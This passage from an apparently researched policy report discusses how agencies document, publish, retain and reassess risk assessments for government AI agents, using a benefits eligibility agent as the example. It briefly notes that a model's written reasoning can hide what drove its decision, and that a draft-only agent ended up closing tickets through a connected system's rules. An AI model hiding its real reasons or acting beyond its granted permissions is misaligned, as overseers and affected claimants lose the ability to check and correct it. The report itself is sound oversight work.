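> The agent wrongly refused 2 of 300 claims from people with no fixed address, compared with 1 of 5,000 claims overall. It treated a care-of address as proof that the claimant lived with the householder. It now sends every claim with a care-of or blank address to a caseworker, and did so for all 120 such claims in a retest. Someone who gives an old address could still be wrongly refused, and staff look for this when they check refusals.

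An engineer can use the repaired entry to avoid reintroducing the fault, and a homeless claimant's adviser can use it in an appeal. The weak version is realistic. For example, the performance entry in DSIT's record describes how the team tested GOV.UK Chat but contains no scores, even though the standard has a field for them.

### The assessment record and the activity log

An assessment record covers what the agency tested, expected and accepted before launch. After launch, an activity log shows what the agent did in each case. For a refused claim, the log should include the documents the agent opened, the figures it took from them, the rule it applied, every tool it used, and anything a caseworker changed.

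An appeal may need both the log and the assessment record. Suppose the log shows that the agent read a claimant's fortnightly pay as weekly pay, which doubled the income it counted. That is enough to correct this decision. The assessment record would show whether testers had already seen the error and how the agency responded. If the agency knew about the error and launched without fixing it, it should look for other affected households rather than wait for them to appeal.

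Each log entry should carry the number of the approved version. Otherwise the agency might defend a refusal from June with test results for a version it introduced in August.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls for "transparent, auditable reasoning logs." These can help staff follow an agent's steps, but a model's written reasoning may not include what drove its decision, as the hiring experiments showed. The figures and tool calls are better evidence because ordinary software can record them independently of the model.

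A detailed log also creates a privacy risk, since it can become a second copy of every claimant's file. The Digital Transformation Agency warns that agents may retain too much data, and it wants agencies to secure the logs when they shut down an agent. The benefits agency could log a link to each bank statement and the figure taken from it, rather than copy the whole statement.

### What to publish and what to withhold

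Under the UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy*, an agency imagines that it has written the full record and received a freedom-of-information request for it. It then publishes whatever it would have to release. The policy recommends giving less detail where something is sensitive, such as by describing a data source broadly. If the agency has to leave out a whole field, it can mark the field "EXEMPT" and give the reason, so that readers know information is missing.

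The test still leaves room for argument. In a case before the ICO, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays UK benefits, cited the policy's general rule that departments needn't publish exempt information. That rule alone can't settle an information request, because the policy takes its exemptions from freedom-of-information law.

For the eligibility agent, the agency should publish its powers, error rates, results by group, both reviews and the reasons for launching. It could reasonably withhold:

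- claimants' documents from the test files
- results for groups so small that a reader could identify someone
- the wording of attacks that still work
- the exact patterns that lead to a fraud check

People could misuse the last two, but fixing a weakness is better than keeping it secret. The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance (2023) points out that if the information in a record creates a security risk, the tool very likely has vulnerabilities that need fixing anyway. The agency could withhold a working attack until it has a fix, then publish a description.

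Suppliers may also object to publication. The UK policy warns that using the commercial exemption too broadly would defeat its purpose, and advises public bodies to make their expectations clear when they invite bids. An agency has much more leverage at that stage than after it signs a contract.

Other governments publish less. According to Future of Privacy Forum (2025), Californian businesses regularly send their regulator information about their assessments, but hand over the full reports only when the regulator or the state's attorney general demands them. In the EU, public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems, with a summary of the Article 27 findings. For law enforcement, migration and border control, the entries contain fewer details and go into a non-public section (ai-act-law.eu). People may therefore learn less about a system that affects their asylum claim than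 about one that affects their housing benefit.

Publishing the record could make the people who write it more cautious. A reviewer who expects press coverage might soften an objection, or raise it by phone instead of in writing. The agency can reduce this problem by keeping one full record and producing the public version from it, with every omission marked. Auditors and appeal bodies should be able to see the full version. A claimant who appeals should get any withheld finding that bears on their case, unless disclosing it would create a specific danger.

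The public version also has to be readable. The UK standard has a short first tier for the general public and a longer second tier for readers such as journalists and charities. Canada requires departments to publish in an accessible format and in both official languages. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells them to have privacy officials review the assessment before publishing it.

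### How long to keep records

The agency should keep the record for as long as someone could challenge a decision made under it, which can be many years. Some people affected by Robodebt will still be waiting for compensation about 13 years after the scheme began.

Legal minimums for retention periods vary a lot. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but it requires providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs for only six months, unless other law sets a different period. California's rules (CPPA, 2026) require a business to keep each assessment for as long as the processing continues or for five years after completing the assessment, whichever is longer.

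Keeping the eligibility agent's log for six months would be too short. If the agent refused a claim in January and the letter got lost, the claimant might learn of the refusal in September, two months after the agency had deleted the evidence. The agency could keep the main log entry for as long as it keeps the claim file, and delete bulky technical data sooner. Keeping the assessment record for the life of the agent plus ten years would be a cautious choice.

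The information agent is a harder case because it has no claim files. GOV.UK Chat keeps questions and answers for only 12 months. This limits the privacy risk, but someone may discover a wrong answer after that period ends. If they had saved a dated copy, they would still have a record, and the agency would not have to store everyone's questions for years.

The agency should also keep every superseded version. California's rules require this. If an update overwrote the old record, a claimant refused under the earlier version couldn't find out what the agency knew at the time.

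### Why a low-risk finding needs its own record

When the agency rates an agent as low-risk, outside experts won't review it and testers will run fewer cases, so a mistaken rating may go unnoticed for longer than a mistake in a full assessment. A short written reason for the rating gives someone else a chance to catch the mistake.

M-25-21 and the EU AI Act already require written reasons for treating a listed use as lower-risk. In the United States, the chief AI officer must give OMB those reasons on request and can reverse the lower-risk finding at any time.

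These duties cover only uses that already appear on a list. The information agent is probably on neither list, so the agency could classify it as low-risk without writing anything. It would do better to write a finding for every agent, including the strongest argument against its own conclusion:

> The information agent belongs in the lowest tier. It answers from published guidance, can't open claim files and doesn't decide claims. The best argument for a higher tier is that a wrong deadline could cost someone months of benefit. Staff have written and checked all 40 deadline answers, and the helpline can confirm them. This finding no longer holds if the agent gets access to claim files, regularly tells individual claimants whether they are eligible, or becomes the only source of help for some claimants. A. Lindqvist, benefits appeals team, 15 February 2027.

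Someone outside the project team should sign the finding, because the team saves weeks of work if the answer is "low". A finding of this length might take only half an hour to write, since most teams take three to five hours to write a full UK transparency record once they have the information, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance.

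## Finding understated assessments and deciding when to reassess

A low-risk finding can be wrong even if the person who signed it was honest. It can also be right when signed but wrong six months later, after an engineer has given the agent another tool. The agency needs to check for both problems after launch, because nobody else is likely to.

### How an agent ends up in too low a tier

Assessments are most often understated because the team that wants to launch the agent also scores it, and gives itself the benefit of the doubt on close questions. Some questionnaires make this easier by giving unknown risks the lowest score. A typical sign is a total just below a boundary, especially if an earlier draft was above it. The second, independent rating recommended earlier is a good check if the raters don't see the first score, the launch date or the team's description of the product.

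An owner can also split one agent into several small ones. A "document collector", a "data matcher" and a "queue sorter" might each look harmless on its own form, although together they do everything the case-preparation agent does. Engineers often split agents for good technical reasons, so a split alone proves nothing. A split is more suspicious if the agents share an owner and a launch date, and each later agent works only on the previous one's output. To check, a reviewer can follow ten claims from arrival to decision, list every agent involved and rate the whole chain as one agent.

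#### "Supports" in place of "decides"

A change of wording can lower an agent's tier without changing the agent. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 US federal inventories. Of the uses that agencies rated as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 stayed in the riskier class in 2025 and 32 left it, including nine that the Department of Justice used for law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI's output wasn't "the principal basis" for a decision. The government had narrowed the test between the two inventories, so some of these changes may be correct.

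In *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Friedler told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to ask whether it is part of the decision-making process. The second question is close to Canada's test and would suit a benefits agency's first screening.

After launch, a sign of an understated assessment is that caseworkers almost never depart from the agent's output, or decide faster than they could read the file. The word "supports" may have been accurate at launch and become inaccurate as caseworkers came to rely on the agent. The agency can check for this by repeating the planted-error test every year.

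#### A pilot that never ends

FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes a tool that US immigration enforcement uses to capture and analyse licence plates. The Department of Homeland Security reported that the tool became operational in September 2025. In its July 2026 inventory update, the department moved the tool back to "pilot" without giving a reason and deleted the entries on the tool's safeguards, which had all read "in-progress". Pilots can be exempt from the federal minimum practices. The same update showed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

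A pilot deserves a closer look if it affects real people and has no end date, or if someone has extended it twice. The agency can set an expiry date on the pilot agent's login and cap the number of claims it may handle. The pilot then stops automatically unless someone approves more time or more claims.

### Checking the agents that nobody is worried about

In a blind rating, both raters rely on the same inventory, so they will both miss any tool it leaves out. An administrator should therefore export a list of what the agent's account can currently do and compare it with the approved record. Software can repeat this every night and switch off any permission that isn't in the record until someone has assessed it. A person still has to look for automatic rules in connected systems, like the one that let a draft-only agent close tickets.

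The agency should also reassess a sample of its lowest-tier agents. Suppose it has 40 of them and four belong in a higher tier. A random sample of 10 has a 70% chance of including at least one of the four, and a sample of 20 has a 95% chance. The agency would probably find more mistakes for the same work by choosing agents that can open claim files, but only a random sample would let it estimate how common mistakes are. It could choose half the sample each way.

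Any agent that has moved down a tier should go into the sample automatically. In Homeland Security's inventory, for example, Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity tool for travellers as not high-impact, gave no justification and erased the risk management entries it had already completed. The department did explain another downgrade, of a database of visa applicants, saying that the tool works as an advanced search function and isn't a principal basis for any decision. Because that reason is on record, an outsider can dispute it by pointing out that officers use the tool with facial recognition to look for fraud.

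The benefits agency should keep the old assessment whenever it lowers an agent's tier, and have someone outside the project sign the change. It should also give each agent a permanent number. Some federal AI uses have none, so Brookings had to match them by name, and a renamed use would have looked like a new one.

### When employers decide whether a law applies to them

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful test of letting employers decide whether a duty applies to them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. Two employers using the same model can have different duties, because a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

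For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer whose audit wasn't found might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. The paper calls this "null compliance" because an outsider can't count the employers that don't comply.

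Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected or favoured each group more than 80% as often as the most favoured group. Employers have a good reason to keep worse results private, because the city's fines are at most $547,500 a year for a continuing violation and a discrimination case can cost far more. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about the tools of employers that published nothing.

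New York State's comptroller later examined how the city enforced the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the test calls never reached the department. Some of the 17 potential problems may not be violations, but the difference between the two reviews still strongly supports having a second person review the same documents.

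The state audit can't show how many employers should have published an audit and didn't. The comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, reports that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI. A benefits agency that samples only the agents on its own list would similarly miss unregistered agents, so it should also search its payment records and login accounts for them.

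The city government has similar trouble with its own AI. A follow-up report by the comptroller in August 2026 found that the city still had no complete inventory, relied on its agencies to report their own tools and carried out some risk assessments only voluntarily, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools. The record number could reflect better reporting, more tools or both.

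### What the published counts can and can't show

#### Canada

The number of published assessments in Canada has grown slowly. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies counted five in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. They suggested that the pandemic had diverted staff and that many departments might not have known about the directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had not disciplined anyone for breaking it. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* put the total at 18 in April 2024, and Kaye's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) put it at 22 that August.

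In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) counted 409 systems in it, from 42 of more than 200 federal bodies. About 160 (39%) were in production. The directive covers only systems that make or support decisions about clients, and nobody has published how many of the 160 needed an assessment. The counts of assessments and systems were also made more than a year apart, so comparing the 22 assessments with the 160 systems doesn't show that most went unassessed.

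Das and colleagues also found that 86% of the registered systems are for internal use, but internal systems can still affect the public. For example, the register includes the model that staff use to sort Employment Insurance recalculations, which affects whether someone's benefit goes up. The case-preparation agent would also be an internal tool.

In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa recommends linking each system in the register to its assessment, if it has one. Readers could then see which systems have none and ask why. The Government of Canada plans a second version of the register by the end of 2026 (*National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, 2026).

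#### The United Kingdom

Making transparency records mandatory for UK central government in 2024 clearly increased the number published. Departments had published only about six before then. There were 59 by May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Tesseract Academy's undated *Algorithmic transparency corpus* has 136 records from 73 public bodies.

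It is unknown whether 136 is most of the tools or a small share. In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that no single reporting system counts every AI tool in use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Departments met a target to publish records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025, but the target left out tools they hadn't identified and those of their associated public bodies. Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* provides a limited outside check. It already listed 55 tools in October 2023, though some belonged to police forces and councils that the duty doesn't cover.

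The government enforces the duty mainly by requiring teams to commit to publishing a record before they get money for a tool. Checking then is sensible, but it could miss a free tool or a new permission for an agent that is already funded.

#### The United States

US agencies rated 445 uses as high-impact, 12.3% of the 2025 federal inventory. Brookings found that over 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies may have safeguards that they left out of the inventory, and the ones they listed may not work.

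Around the April 2026 deadline, some agencies completed missing entries and others reclassified some of their AI uses. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs completed the entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two Copilot tools. Waivers, which let agencies skip a practice openly, were rare.

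Relabelling near a deadline is a reason to look more closely, even if an office assistant such as Copilot may well belong in the lower class. The inventories rarely contain enough detail to show whether an agency was correcting a label or evading requirements. In July, Homeland Security changed a label in the other direction, moving an airport screening tool into the high-impact class and adding details of its safeguards, though it described an appeal process as "not applicable".

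### What should trigger a reassessment

Canada requires departments to update an assessment on a schedule and whenever a system's function or scope changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems with many clients, high volumes, fast-changing surroundings or a high impact level. The Government of Canada's guide on agents also lists changes to tools, data sources, permissions and the law as reasons to reassess. It omits a new model version and the loss of a human reviewer, either of which could greatly change how many people an agent harms.

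Treating every change alike would waste most of the effort. A short reassessment might take two or three days, in which the team repeats the tests the change could affect, updates the record and gets the owner's signature. In a full reassessment, the agency redoes the inventory, sets the tier again and completes every step for that tier. The choice should depend mostly on whether the change could make the worst result for a person more serious, let a fault reach many more people, or remove someone who was catching errors.

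| Change | A short reassessment is enough if | A full one is needed if |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | The agent only reads more of what it already reads | It can now change a record, send something or reach another system |
| New data | The same kind of data comes from a new source | The data is sensitive or concerns people who weren't in the files before |
| Model or prompt update | Results stay within the approved limits | Results fall outside them, or the agent now works in a different way |
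| New group of people | The group's own test results are as good | The same error would hurt this group more |
| Higher volume | Staff for checks and appeals increase in step | Caseworkers get less time per claim, or one fault could reach twice as many people |
| Incident | The team knows the cause and has fixed it, and few people were affected | The cause is unclear, or the tests should have caught it |
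| Loss of the human reviewer | A trained replacement starts at once | The check disappears or gets shorter |
| Change in the law | Only a figure changes, such as a savings limit | The agent has to apply a new condition |

Model updates will be the most common reason to reassess, and repeating the tests takes fairly little work. Caseworkers have already determined the correct answers for the eligibility agent's past claims, so they need to read only those that the new version decides differently. If those make up 1% of 5,000 claims and each takes 20 minutes, the work takes about 17 hours. The agency should replace some of the test claims every year, because a team that keeps adjusting an agent to the same claims will eventually get good results on those claims but not necessarily on others.

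Higher volume is easy to overlook as a reason to reassess because the agent itself hasn't changed. Suppose caseworkers have just the eight minutes they need to check the case-preparation agent's work on each claim carefully. If claims rise by half with no new staff, they will have just over five minutes for each. They may start missing errors they used to catch, so the agency should repeat the planted-error test.

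After a serious incident, the agency should stop the action that caused the harm before reassessing. If the eligibility agent has wrongly refused several claims for the same reason, it can keep approving claims while caseworkers take over the refusals.

Several short reassessments in a row can hide a large change. An agent might get a new data source in March, a new model in May and a new group of claimants in July, with good reason each time to do only a short reassessment. After every third short reassessment, or once a year, someone should compare the agent with the version that last had a full assessment.

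### GOV.UK Chat's move from answers to actions

GDS's plans for GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot, would set off several of these triggers. In late 2025 it described the idea that the chatbot could "evolve from providing answers to performing actions", according to Biometric Update's *GOV.UK Chat rolls out in beta as GDS plans agentic AI deployments*. GDS could also imagine passing users to a department's own AI agent, and was experimenting with the technology for this. Part of the inspiration is Ukraine's Diia.AI, where a user can request an income certificate in the chat and receive it in their online account.

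GDS has released the chatbot in stages so far, and it could add powers in the same way. These steps are hypothetical, apart from the general idea of actions and handovers:

| New power | What could happen to the user | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the right online service | They start the wrong form and lose some time | Short |
| Passes the conversation to a department's agent | That agent acts on a wrong detail, or private information goes to the wrong department | Full, covering both agents together |
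| Orders a document, such as an income certificate | Someone else receives details of their income | Full |
| Sends a claim or reports a change of circumstances | A wrong figure cuts a payment or creates a debt | Full, and at least the middle tier |

Much of the existing evidence would no longer apply. The 90% accuracy figure comes from comparing answers with published guidance, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbot would enter the right date in a form. The chatbot's filters against personal data would also need a new design, because an agent needs a person's identity to order their income certificate.

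In GDS's own example, a parent asks what help they can get with a new baby, and the answer combines guidance from the departments for tax, benefits and education. If an agent could also fill in the parent's claims, a mistake could have wider effects. One wrong date of birth might end up in several departments' records, and the parent would have to correct each of them.

A user can also check a bad answer before acting on it, or ignore it. The agent could keep some of that protection by showing the completed form and waiting for the user to confirm it. GDS would then need to test whether users notice planted errors, as the benefits agency tests its caseworkers.

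### Do agents change too often for a pre-launch assessment?

Engineers might reasonably object that a pre-deployment assessment is soon out of date. Providers release new models every few months, and a team may edit its prompt every week. If the agency repeated the eligibility agent's 250-day assessment for four model updates a year, it would need 1,000 working days, or between four and five full-time staff for one agent. If it didn't repeat the assessment, it would be relying on tests of a version it no longer uses.

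The complaint is right about test results but much less so about authority. A model can change without any action by the deployer, but an agent usually gains the power to refuse claims because someone at the agency grants it. The inventory, the legal advice and the list of forbidden actions can therefore stay valid through many updates, as long as the technical limits hold. The approval in the eligibility agent's record ends when the model or prompt changes, but a short reassessment can renew it if the new version passes the same tests with the same permissions.

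The agency can also approve a series of stages in advance. The Government of Canada recommends starting with read-only access where possible, adding the power to act only for the step that needs it, and increasing permissions as experience grows. For the eligibility agent, the stages might be:

1. It decides claims on paper only.
2. It approves simple claims, up to 100 a day.
3. It also proposes refusals, and a caseworker decides each one.
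4. It refuses claims by itself, up to 150 a day.

Each stage needs a pass mark set in advance, such as a wrongful refusal rate below 0.1% before the agent moves to stage 4. If monthly checks then show a higher rate, the agent goes back to stage 3 until the team has found the cause. The agency can make this return automatic, so no manager has to choose between clearing the backlog and protecting claimants.

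Working in stages is risky because each step looks small and a team with a backlog will want to take the next one. An agency could end up with an agent it would never have approved in one go. It should therefore assess stage 4 in full before starting stage 2, including whether the law allows it, and rule stage 4 out then if the law does not.

Preset limits also give only partial protection. With a cap of 150 refusals a day, a fault that goes unnoticed for 20 working days could still affect up to 3,000 households. A cap on the agent's actions also doesn't make up for a closed helpline or the loss of half the agency's caseworkers. Someone who knows the service has to notice when changes like these make the approval out of date, so the agent's owner should hear about staffing changes and office closures as well as software updates.
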